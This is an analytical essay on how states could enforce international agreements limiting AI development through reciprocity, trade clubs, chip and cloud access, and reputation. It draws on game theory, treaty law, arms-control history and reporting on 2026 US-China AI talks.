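# Enforcing AI Agreements Between States Through Reciprocity, Trade, Chip Access and Reputation

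## How an agreement can be enforced with no authority above states

States can agree to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), but no world government exists to punish a state that breaks such an agreement. The parties have to enforce it themselves, by penalizing a breach or removing the gain from it. Short of war, they have four main ways to do this: answering a breach in kind, closing their markets to the violator, cutting off its supply of AI chips and computing power, and trusting it less in later dealings.

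Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Eighteen months later, one of them secretly trains a model with three times that amount, and the other finds out. No police force can make the violator comply, and a court can do little more. The International Court of Justice hears a case between states only if both have consented, and neither country accepts its jurisdiction in general. The UN Security Council could enforce a judgment, but both countries hold a veto there. An agreement between such states lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning each side keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

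### Finding a breach and answering it

Verification establishes whether a breach occurred, and enforcement penalizes the violator. A penalty deters little if nobody expects to be caught. A state that would lose 100 if caught, and sees a one in five chance of that, has an expected loss of 20, so it will cheat if the gain is larger. The violator also keeps whatever it gains during the detection lag, which is the time between the start of a breach and the moment others can prove and answer it. A trained model, for example, can be copied in hours and still exists after inspectors arrive.

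In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten write that an agreement that works by controlling hardware has to keep monitored chips from forbidden uses, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as violations come to require less computing power. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for about 15 percent, though it searched only for large sites. Intelligence agencies would presumably do better.

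Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement" more broadly, to include devices that physically stop a violation, such as kill switches on chips. These devices work while the host state tolerates them. If it expels the inspectors, the agreement depends entirely on penalties, which they treat as a separate part of an agreement and leave aside.

### What states would limit, and where the chips come from

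AI restraint could take several forms. A compute cap limits the computing power ("compute") used for AI, measured either as the total operations in a training run or as the operations per second that a group of chips can perform. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible, for instance by setting a minimum interval between generations of models. Shared safety standards would require certain tests or safeguards before a developer trains or releases a model, without limiting the speed of development. The choice affects enforcement because, once the facts are known, a simple calculation shows whether a party has exceeded a cap, while governments could disagree at length over whether a safety test was good enough. However, if dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, the parties have to keep lowering the cap.

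A few firms supply the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds the processor, and TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins the two. A stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes a complete halt in production technically feasible, but they do not assess whether the governments concerned would order one. Many data-centre owners rent out compute through the cloud, so a developer can use chips abroad without importing any (remote access). Of the eight detailed proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap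 and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips and only one would restrict cloud access for states outside the agreement.

### What the law allows the injured state to do

International law gives an injured state some recourse. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty does this, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty, in whole or in part. The rule for treaties with more parties is stricter. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they agree unanimously, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the violator. Any party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. This last provision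 was drafted with disarmament treaties in mind and would probably cover an AI cap. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

Article 65 requires the injured state to give notice and then, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. Three months is a long time in frontier AI, so the negotiators of an AI treaty would do well to include a shorter timetable, which the Convention allows. Suspending a treaty also does not reverse the breach. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. The United States suspended the treaty in February 2019 and withdrew six months later, but Russia kept the missile.

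A state can go further by taking countermeasures, which are acts that would normally violate an obligation to another state but are excused because that state broke its own obligation first. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply. Its response must be proportionate, avoid force and be reversible as far as possible. It must also end once the violator complies. Many useful measures need no such excuse because they only withhold a benefit the injured state never owed, which lawyers call retorsion. Refusing to sell chips is mostly retorsion, although world trade rules restrict export bans, and a government that imposes one may have to rely on the national security exception.

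*Outcasting*, a 2011 article by the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, argues that a legal system can also work by shutting violators out of benefits that its members share. The article responds to an old objection that international law is not really law because nobody can impose it by force. The medieval Church practised outcasting through excommunication. The World Trade Organization has no officers to send to a country that loses a case and ignores the ruling, but it can authorise the winner to withdraw trade concessions. The argument is persuasive for states that value the benefits of membership, but less so when the violator can supply itself or the members would rather keep trading with it.

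### Four tools and the hardest target

The tools differ in who has to act and who is harmed when they are used. The speeds below are rough and are measured from when someone detects the breach.

| Tool | Who acts | What they withhold | How fast it bites | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The other parties to the agreement | Their own restraint | They can resume at once; catching up may take months | Everyone exposed to the risks of faster AI development |
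| Trade and market access | States with large markets | Entry for the violator's goods, services or firms | Months to years | Importers, consumers, and exporters hit by retaliation |
| Chip access | Governments with authority over chokepoint firms and cloud providers | Rented compute, new chips, chipmaking tools | Days for rented compute, months for chips, years for tools | Chip and cloud firms that lose a customer |
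| Reputation | Any state that might deal with the violator later | Trust in its future promises | At the next negotiation, perhaps years away | States that would have gained from those later deals |

Several of these measures would probably work against a small country that imports all its chips. Enforcement is harder against a determined major power, which can make much of what others deny it, can retaliate against states that punish it, and sees the stakes as vital.

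China comes close to meeting all three conditions. It makes its own AI chips, though they are inferior, and its hold on rare-earth minerals gives it a way to retaliate. It also seems willing to make sacrifices for independence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply chain. He thought that effort was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

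The United States can also be the determined major power against which an agreement has to be enforced. Its companies design the leading chips and run the largest clouds. They depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands, so in principle those three could restrict American AI development more than China could. But all three rely on the United States for their defence, so they seem unlikely to try. The United States also has its leadership in AI at stake, and President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve that leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

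### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. In Beijing in May they discussed guardrails but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September officials held a first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, the only one of the three meetings to produce AI commitments that both governments have put in writing.

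The AI understandings between China and the United States are short. In the Chinese version, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides establish an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same, but uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, instead of "AI", and "by November" instead of "in November". Neither version limits AI development, allows inspections or sets penalties.

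Even the incident channel was mostly an outline. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents either side should report, or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Such a hotline could still help slightly with enforcement by letting an accused state explain itself before the other side retaliates.

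The accounts of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, do not match. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails without saying what they were. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), lists no AI agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

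The most specific claim came a day later from Bessent, who told CNBC the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Neither government has published an agreed text, and as of 28 November neither had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It would in any case govern the use of AI in war and would not limit AI training. A fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

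The two leading AI powers have not promised each other to limit their AI development, so neither has had to punish the other for breaking such a promise. Evidence on the four tools has to come from fields such as arms control, trade disputes and economic sanctions, and from American controls on chip exports. Arms control agreements set limits that some states broke, but they mostly covered weapons that changed slowly and that inspectors could count. The chip controls are a closer comparison because an agreement enforced through chip access would also rely on withholding chips.

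US chip controls test a different bargain from a chip-access condition, which would offer to relax the controls if China accepted a limit on AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. In the remarks that AsiaOne carried, Bessent spoke of keeping an American lead and did not offer such an exchange. The controls are therefore fair evidence on whether suppliers can keep compute from China, but very little evidence on whether China would accept a limit to get it.

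## The case for reciprocity: each side keeps the limit while the other does

Reciprocity means keeping a commitment as long as the other side keeps its own, and answering a breach in kind. Under a cap on training runs, the United States would stay below the cap as long as China did, and would train a larger model if China broke it. The United States would need no allies or sanctions law to do this, and it would be withdrawing the restraint that China presumably signed the agreement to get.

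Much of the argument comes from Cold War arms control. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), treated arms control as cooperation between potential enemies, who need a shared interest in avoiding war but don't need to be friends. Schelling had already suggested, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that parties who distrust each other should split a large bargain into a series of small ones. Each can then test the other's good faith while risking little, and neither wants to cheat early and lose the remaining bargains.

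In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side begin by announcing a small concession, carrying it out on schedule and inviting the other side to match it. The first side would go further if the other did, and would meet exploitation with a response of similar size. President Kennedy tried something close to this in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed within two months, but the governments had been negotiating a ban for years, so the speech may deserve only part of the credit.

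### Axelrod's tournaments

Game theorists usually study reciprocity through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets T (temptation), and the cooperator gets S (sucker's payoff). Both get R (reward) if they cooperate and P (punishment) if they cheat, with T > R > P > S. If they play only once, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up with P although both would prefer R. If they play repeatedly, a player who cheats in one round can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

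Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against each other, with T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. Each program met every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of 200 rounds, according to Szabó and Fáth's survey *Evolutionary games on graphs*. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the result and ran a second tournament with 63 entries, hiding the length of the matches so that nobody could plan to cheat in the last round. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod thought it succeeded largely because it never cheated first, retaliated at once, forgave at once and was easy for others to understand.

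The result has held up fairly well. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980s code working and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs. However, the field suited it, because many entrants had read about the first tournament and wrote programs that would get along with tit-for-tat. Players cooperated on about three quarters of all moves. When Knight and colleagues put the original entries into a field of 272 programs, none of them finished higher than sixteenth. These results show that reciprocity does well among others who reciprocate, but they are weaker evidence that it would work against a rival who joined the agreement to exploit it.

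Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied these ideas to governments in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). They argued that cooperation is easier when the players are few, share a large interest and expect to deal with each other for a long time. It also helps if the stakes stay regular and each player has reliable information about the others and learns quickly when they change course. An AI agreement between the United States and China would involve only two main players, but it would do worse on the reliability of information and how quickly each side would learn of changes. It would do worse still on regular stakes, since a violation in 2030 could matter far more than the same violation in 2027.

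Keohane's *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986) distinguishes specific reciprocity, in which two parties exchange things of roughly equal value in a set order, from diffuse reciprocity, in which a state contributes to a group and expects to benefit over time without keeping a strict account. Rivals who distrust each other would have to start with specific reciprocity, with each accepting a cap in exchange for the other's. Keohane warned that specific reciprocity can also lock them into a feud.

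### How long a violation can stay hidden

The repeated game gives a precise limit on the detection lag. Let d be the weight a government puts on the next period relative to the current one, so that at d=0.9 a payoff next period counts for 90 percent of the same payoff now. A government that always keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1−d).

Now suppose it cheats, the other side notices only after k periods, and cooperation then ends for good. The cheat gets T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth

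T(1−d^k)/(1−d) + d^k·P/(1−d).

Restraint pays at least as well when R ≥ T(1−d^k) + d^k·P. Collecting the terms in d^k gives the condition

d^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. At d=0.9, the agreement survives a detection lag of up to six periods, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. At d=0.7, it survives a lag of only one period, because 0.7^2 is 0.49. If a period is three months, the longest workable lag is a year and a half for the more patient government and three months for the less patient one. A government may put less weight on later periods because of temperament, but also because it expects to lose office or expects the agreement to collapse anyway.

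Ending cooperation for good is a harsher penalty than tit-for-tat, which lets the violator back in as soon as it complies. Against tit-for-tat, a state can cheat once, take T, accept S in the next period while the other side retaliates, and then return to R. It gains T−R now and loses R−S one period later, so cheating does not pay if

d ≥ (T−R)/(R−S).

With the same payoffs, the minimum d is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the permanent penalty at a lag of one period, so the milder penalty requires more patient governments. If a violation stays hidden for k periods and the response also lasts k periods, the condition becomes d^k ≥ 2/3. A government with d = 0.9 can then be trusted to keep the limit at a lag of up to three periods, compared with six under the permanent penalty.

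These formulas assume that every period is alike, which describes AI poorly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops that assumption and models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models, but their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more compute and catches up with the leader's paused models sooner. A follower that started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The time to respond falls by about half over those two years, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

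In Gan's example, cheating stops being attractive once the chance of catching it in time reaches 32 percent, which comes from the same ratio, (T−R)/(T−P), with different payoffs. The two countries have to search harder as the time to respond shrinks, and after about 19 months the search costs more than either gains from the agreement. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last about 32 months. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. With a two-month delay between finding a violation and resuming development, the agreement ends in month 11 instead. Closer rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

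Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates deserve little weight. The more convincing result is that an agreement freezing models but letting compute grow will need faster detection each year. A 32 percent chance of detection is only enough to make cheating not worth the risk, and a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

### Reaction time and errors in the laboratory

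Experiments with paid volunteers support the model's emphasis on speed. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, with payoffs accumulating throughout. When players could switch at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent in most versions of the game. When Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into eight periods, so that a player who cheated kept the gain until the next period began, cooperation was less than half as common. Cooperation rose almost linearly as they shortened the periods. Nothing was hidden from the players, so the experiment separates the effect of slow responses from the effect of doubt about what the other player did.

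In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied cooperation between players who could not be sure whether a breach was intended. Each round had a 7 in 8 chance of being followed by another. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's chosen move with probability 1 in 8, and players saw only their partner's resulting move. They cooperated in about a third of moves where cooperation offered the smallest gains and about 60 percent where it offered larger ones. With the largest gains and no errors, the rate was roughly 80 percent. Where cooperating could leave a player better off, the successful players tended to be lenient, letting a first apparent breach pass and retaliating after two or three.

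Intelligence findings are noisy, and the other side cannot see them. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette compared perfect information, noisy signals that both players saw, and noisy signals that each player saw privately. Their subjects kept cooperating in all three settings, and were again more lenient when the signals were noisy.

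This is encouraging for reciprocity in general, but it applies less well to AI, because a government can safely overlook a first violation only if one violation does little damage. The volunteers were also playing for small sums and didn't have to justify their leniency to a legislature.

### False alarms and feuds

Tit-for-tat handles errors badly. Suppose two states both follow it, and one wrongly concludes that the other has trained an oversized model. It retaliates, the other sees a breach and retaliates in turn, and the two keep alternating until another mistake breaks the pattern. With Axelrod's payoffs, each averages 2.5 per round while they alternate, instead of 3. Another mistake can tip them into constant mutual cheating, at 1 per round. In a long enough game with occasional random errors, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes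 and average 2.25, the same as if each chose every move by tossing a coin. This is true however rare the errors are.

Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with 1 percent of moves reversed at random. The share of cooperative moves fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Otto Borufsen's entry, which mostly copied its opponent but could break out of alternating retaliation, overtook tit-for-tat.

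Generous tit-for-tat repairs much of the damage by sometimes cooperating after a breach. If it forgives one breach in three, a mistake between two such players leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that, with these payoffs and extremely patient opponents, a player can forgive at most one breach in three before cheating becomes profitable. The tit-for-tat condition above gives lower limits for less patient opponents. A state can forgive about 26 percent of breaches at d=0.9 and only about 5 percent at d=0.7.

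In practice, a government would show generosity by demanding strong proof of a secret training run or giving the accused state time to explain itself, not by forgiving violations at random. Both take time, which counts toward the detection lag. If a treaty limits the lag to six months and states must investigate for five months before they can respond, they have one month to notice the violation.

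### Proposals for a matched AI slowdown

Several groups proposed reciprocal limits in 2025 and 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research until superintelligence can be built safely. Their proposal centres on verification because the parties would not trust each other.

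Under Plan A, the proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, each country would put its chips in data centres that the other could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide at most about 1.5 percent of its compute and would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with it. If that is right, the detection lag matters much less than in Gan's model, where the violator uses its whole national programme. Schelling would probably have liked the moving ceiling, since each increase is a small bargain that either side can refuse.

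In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that each country send inspectors into the other's AI companies, with access to the companies' messages, code and records of computer use. They expect this to catch violations that a cap on compute would miss, such as letting AI systems run their own research. The inspectors would learn many trade secrets, but Choussat and Khoja argue that spies can already get most of them.

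In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), suggested that democracies coordinate a slower pace among their own companies and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the international step as cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". This offer is only partly reciprocal, because China would match American restraint and still not get the restricted chips.

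*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad. China's foreign ministry called the appeal fearmongering, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer thinks this reflects current rivalry and could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. There was little sign of change by 2 December, when Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

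American officials have made a similar argument. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a Center for American Progress report, quotes Bessent saying in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". It also quotes a post by China's state broadcaster insisting that the United States first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress is hopeful that each side might move if the other did, and notes that American companies already face some of the restrictions the post demanded. But mutual refusal is also a stable outcome of the repeated game. If each state expects the other to race, racing is its best reply, and tit-for-tat gives it no reason to stop. Osgood's solution was for one side to make a small first move.

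### The INF Treaty

A major power answered a breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in kind. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to US intelligence, Russia started developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the mid-2000s and was testing it by the end of that decade. American officials raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014.

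Russia denied violating the treaty. It said the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres and accused the United States of its own violations, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. The United States withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources. The treaty's commission for settling such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve this one.

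The United States began with a limited response. In December 2017 it restricted trade with two Russian companies involved in the 9M729 and announced research on its own ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as the missile wasn't flight-tested. It offered to stop the research if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia continued to deploy the 9M729. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in February 2019 both countries suspended the treaty. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after leaving it, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

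Answering in kind freed the United States from a limit that it said only it was keeping, but it did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia used a new intermediate-range missile against Ukraine in November 2024, and in August 2025 it dropped the deployment moratorium it had declared after the treaty ended.

The threat was probably weak because neither side valued the treaty enough. President Putin had complained since 2007 that other countries near Russia had such missiles while Russia could not have them. Many American officials wanted them too, because China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of them. In the model, a state that prefers P to R loses nothing when cooperation ends. The United States also withdrew more than a decade after the first suspected work on the missile, so the case is little evidence of how a prompt response would work. For AI, the more worrying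 fact is that the treaty's inspections had ended years before the dispute began.

### When retaliation harms the state that retaliates

Restarting AI development is a stranger penalty than building a missile. The injured state would be threatening to race, even though the parties would have signed the agreement because they thought racing was dangerous. If the danger is great enough, the violator may reasonably expect the injured state to back down.

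Gan works out when the threat is credible. The injured state restarts if the influence it expects to recover, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, is worth more than the extra cost and risk. In the main example, the influence is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and risk come to 0.8, so the state restarts. The example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 20 percent if only the violator does. If everything else stays fixed, the threat stops being credible once the risk from a two-sided race passes about 53 percent.

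Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. For the first six months of a pause, the leader would rather ignore a violation than resume racing, because safety research has not yet made a race survivable enough. The agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10. At much lower risk, the threat to resume racing is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little by cooperating that they soon stop paying for monitoring. Reciprocity therefore works only when both governments fear a race, but not so much that neither would resume it after a violation.

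Plan A has a severe version of this problem because its participants would keep building data centres during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that AI would improve itself 25 times faster than it would have without the deal if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one remedy, which is to destroy the compute built since the deal began. Giving the rival control of kill switches or placing the data centres in third countries would make this possible. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal, because it details how each side could destroy the other's compute if willing to lose its own, but sets out no real procedures for making decisions.

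Defenders of reciprocity can reply that the injured state has responses short of a full race. If China trained one model at three times the cap, the United States could train one of the same size and then return to the cap. Under a shared ceiling, the United States could refuse to raise it until China gave up the model or let inspectors examine it. These responses are less dangerous than a full race, so the threat to use them is more credible. They also deter less, which is why the permissible lag was shorter under tit-for-tat, and they may fail against a violation that puts the violator permanently ahead.

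The United States responded proportionately when Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023. Russia had stopped sharing data and accepting inspections, so the United States withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. It did not add warheads, and both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits. This avoided an immediate build-up, but Russia never resumed inspections, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

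A proportionate response also works only if the violator accepts it as proportionate. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation only if the state that cheated complies while the other side retaliates. A major power that denies having cheated, as Russia did over the 9M729 missile, is likely to treat the response as the first breach and retaliate in turn.

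## The case for trade and market access as the price of membership

A state that answers a breach with a trade barrier does not have to restart its own AI development, which is the main danger of responding in kind. Trade barriers can also put pressure on states that never joined the agreement. In a trade club, members trade freely with each other and put barriers on everyone else, and any state that accepts the club's rules can join. A state will join if the barriers would harm it more than following the rules would.

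Governments have tied trade to treaty membership for decades. Environmental treaties commonly restrict trade with non-members unless they meet the treaty's requirements, according to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023). An AI club would also need to threaten expulsion, so that a member that trained a forbidden model would lose trade and market access until it complied again.

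### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) estimated how high trade barriers would have to be to get countries to join a climate agreement. Cutting emissions costs the country that does it and benefits everyone, so each government would rather leave the cutting to others. In Nordhaus's club, every member keeps a minimum domestic price on carbon dioxide and charges a flat percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus modeled the world as 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price ($12.50, $25, $50 or $100 a ton) and tariff (zero to 10 percent). For each combination, he looked for a set of members that no region or group of regions would gain by changing.

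With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent was enough for full or nearly full membership. At $50, that level of membership required a tariff of about 5 percent. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff left some regions outside. With mid-range tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average global carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff.

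Nordhaus illustrates the incentive with the United States, assuming a carbon price of $25 and that all the other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out, mostly from other countries' cuts, and loses $1.2 billion by joining, so it is $8.2 billion better off outside. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $15.6 billion in trade if it stays out and gains $36.7 billion if it joins, because it then charges the tariff on the countries still outside. Net of the original $8.2 billion, joining is now better by $44.1 billion. Most of the change comes from the tariffs the United States would impose on others, but the $15.6 billion penalty alone would outweigh the $8.2 billion advantage of staying out.

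The failure at $100 matters more for AI. A large country might bear a tenth of the worldwide damage from its own emissions. Acting alone, it would choose a carbon price of $2.50 when the damage is $25 a ton and $10 when the damage is $100. Joining would raise its price by $22.50 or $90, and each further cut in emissions costs more than the last, but the tariff does no more harm at $100 than at $25. A modest tariff can therefore persuade a country to join when restraint costs it fairly little, but not when restraint is expensive. A government that considers an AI limit a minor inconvenience is in the $25 case, while one that thinks it would lose military parity under the limit is probably well past $100.

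Many economists had proposed a narrower penalty, a duty on the carbon emitted in making each imported product. Nordhaus found that this did little, because most emissions don't come from making traded goods. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. A flat tariff on all goods from a country puts its whole export sector at risk, regardless of its emissions. The tariff also benefits the countries that impose it, up to a point, because a large importer can shift part of a small tariff onto foreign sellers. Consumers still bear some of the cost, and the Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* warns that tariffs raise prices at each stage of a supply chain.

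*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. In its model, even the best-designed carbon duties achieved 3.4 percent of the emission cuts that ideal worldwide carbon pricing would. A club achieved between 33 and 68 percent, depending on its founding members. With the European Union and the United States as founders, the club could get every country to accept a carbon price of $53 a ton, and adding China as a founder raised that to $89.

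Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and wanted changes to trade law that would forbid it. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour let outsiders retaliate with trade taxes of their own, and the club still held together. That is reassuring, but their model groups the economy into 18 broad industries, so it does not capture China's control of rare earths, where withholding a small amount of trade can stop a factory. The results also show that a club depends heavily on its founders, and a club aimed at China would lack the member that adds the most leverage.

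### Certifying countries

The most detailed plan for an AI trade club is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify the countries that enforce them. National regulators would certify companies. The organization's auditors would check that a country had passed the necessary laws and that its regulator could enforce them.

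The proposal sketches what those laws might contain. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, and would submit the training plan, data and hardware for review before training. Companies that train large models would need a separate licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed customers. Small countries could ask the organization to monitor their companies.

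The certificate is valuable because it gives a country access to trade with member states. Members would ban imports of AI products, and of other goods whose supply chains include AI, from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to those countries. Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade laws a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from an uncertified one would risk its own certificate. States normally hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule the punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to organize to stop it. But if one very large market left, others might follow, and the rule could collapse.

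Aviation and shipping already work roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Ports can detain ships from countries that fail maritime standards. Enforcement is easier in these industries than in AI because aircraft and ships must physically enter the country enforcing the rules.

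The plan suits a government that wants to comply but struggles to control its companies. It is much weaker against a government that has decided to cheat. National regulators would inspect their own country's developers, which protects trade secrets, but a regulator in Beijing or Washington would be unlikely to report a project its own leaders had ordered. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a secret training run in a military programme would fall outside it. Trager and colleagues set this limit because they expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector and military agreements to take longer.

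The import ban also has the weakness of a carbon duty, because it applies only to goods that contain or depend on AI. A country that kept its best model for its own use and exported steel and clothing would lose little. Nordhaus's results suggest that a club should instead penalize all of an uncertified country's exports.

Trager and colleagues argue that trade makes treaties work, citing *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues' review of 224 studies. The review found that treaties governing trade and finance usually achieved their aims, but this doesn't show that trade penalties make other treaties work. It also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more likely to succeed.

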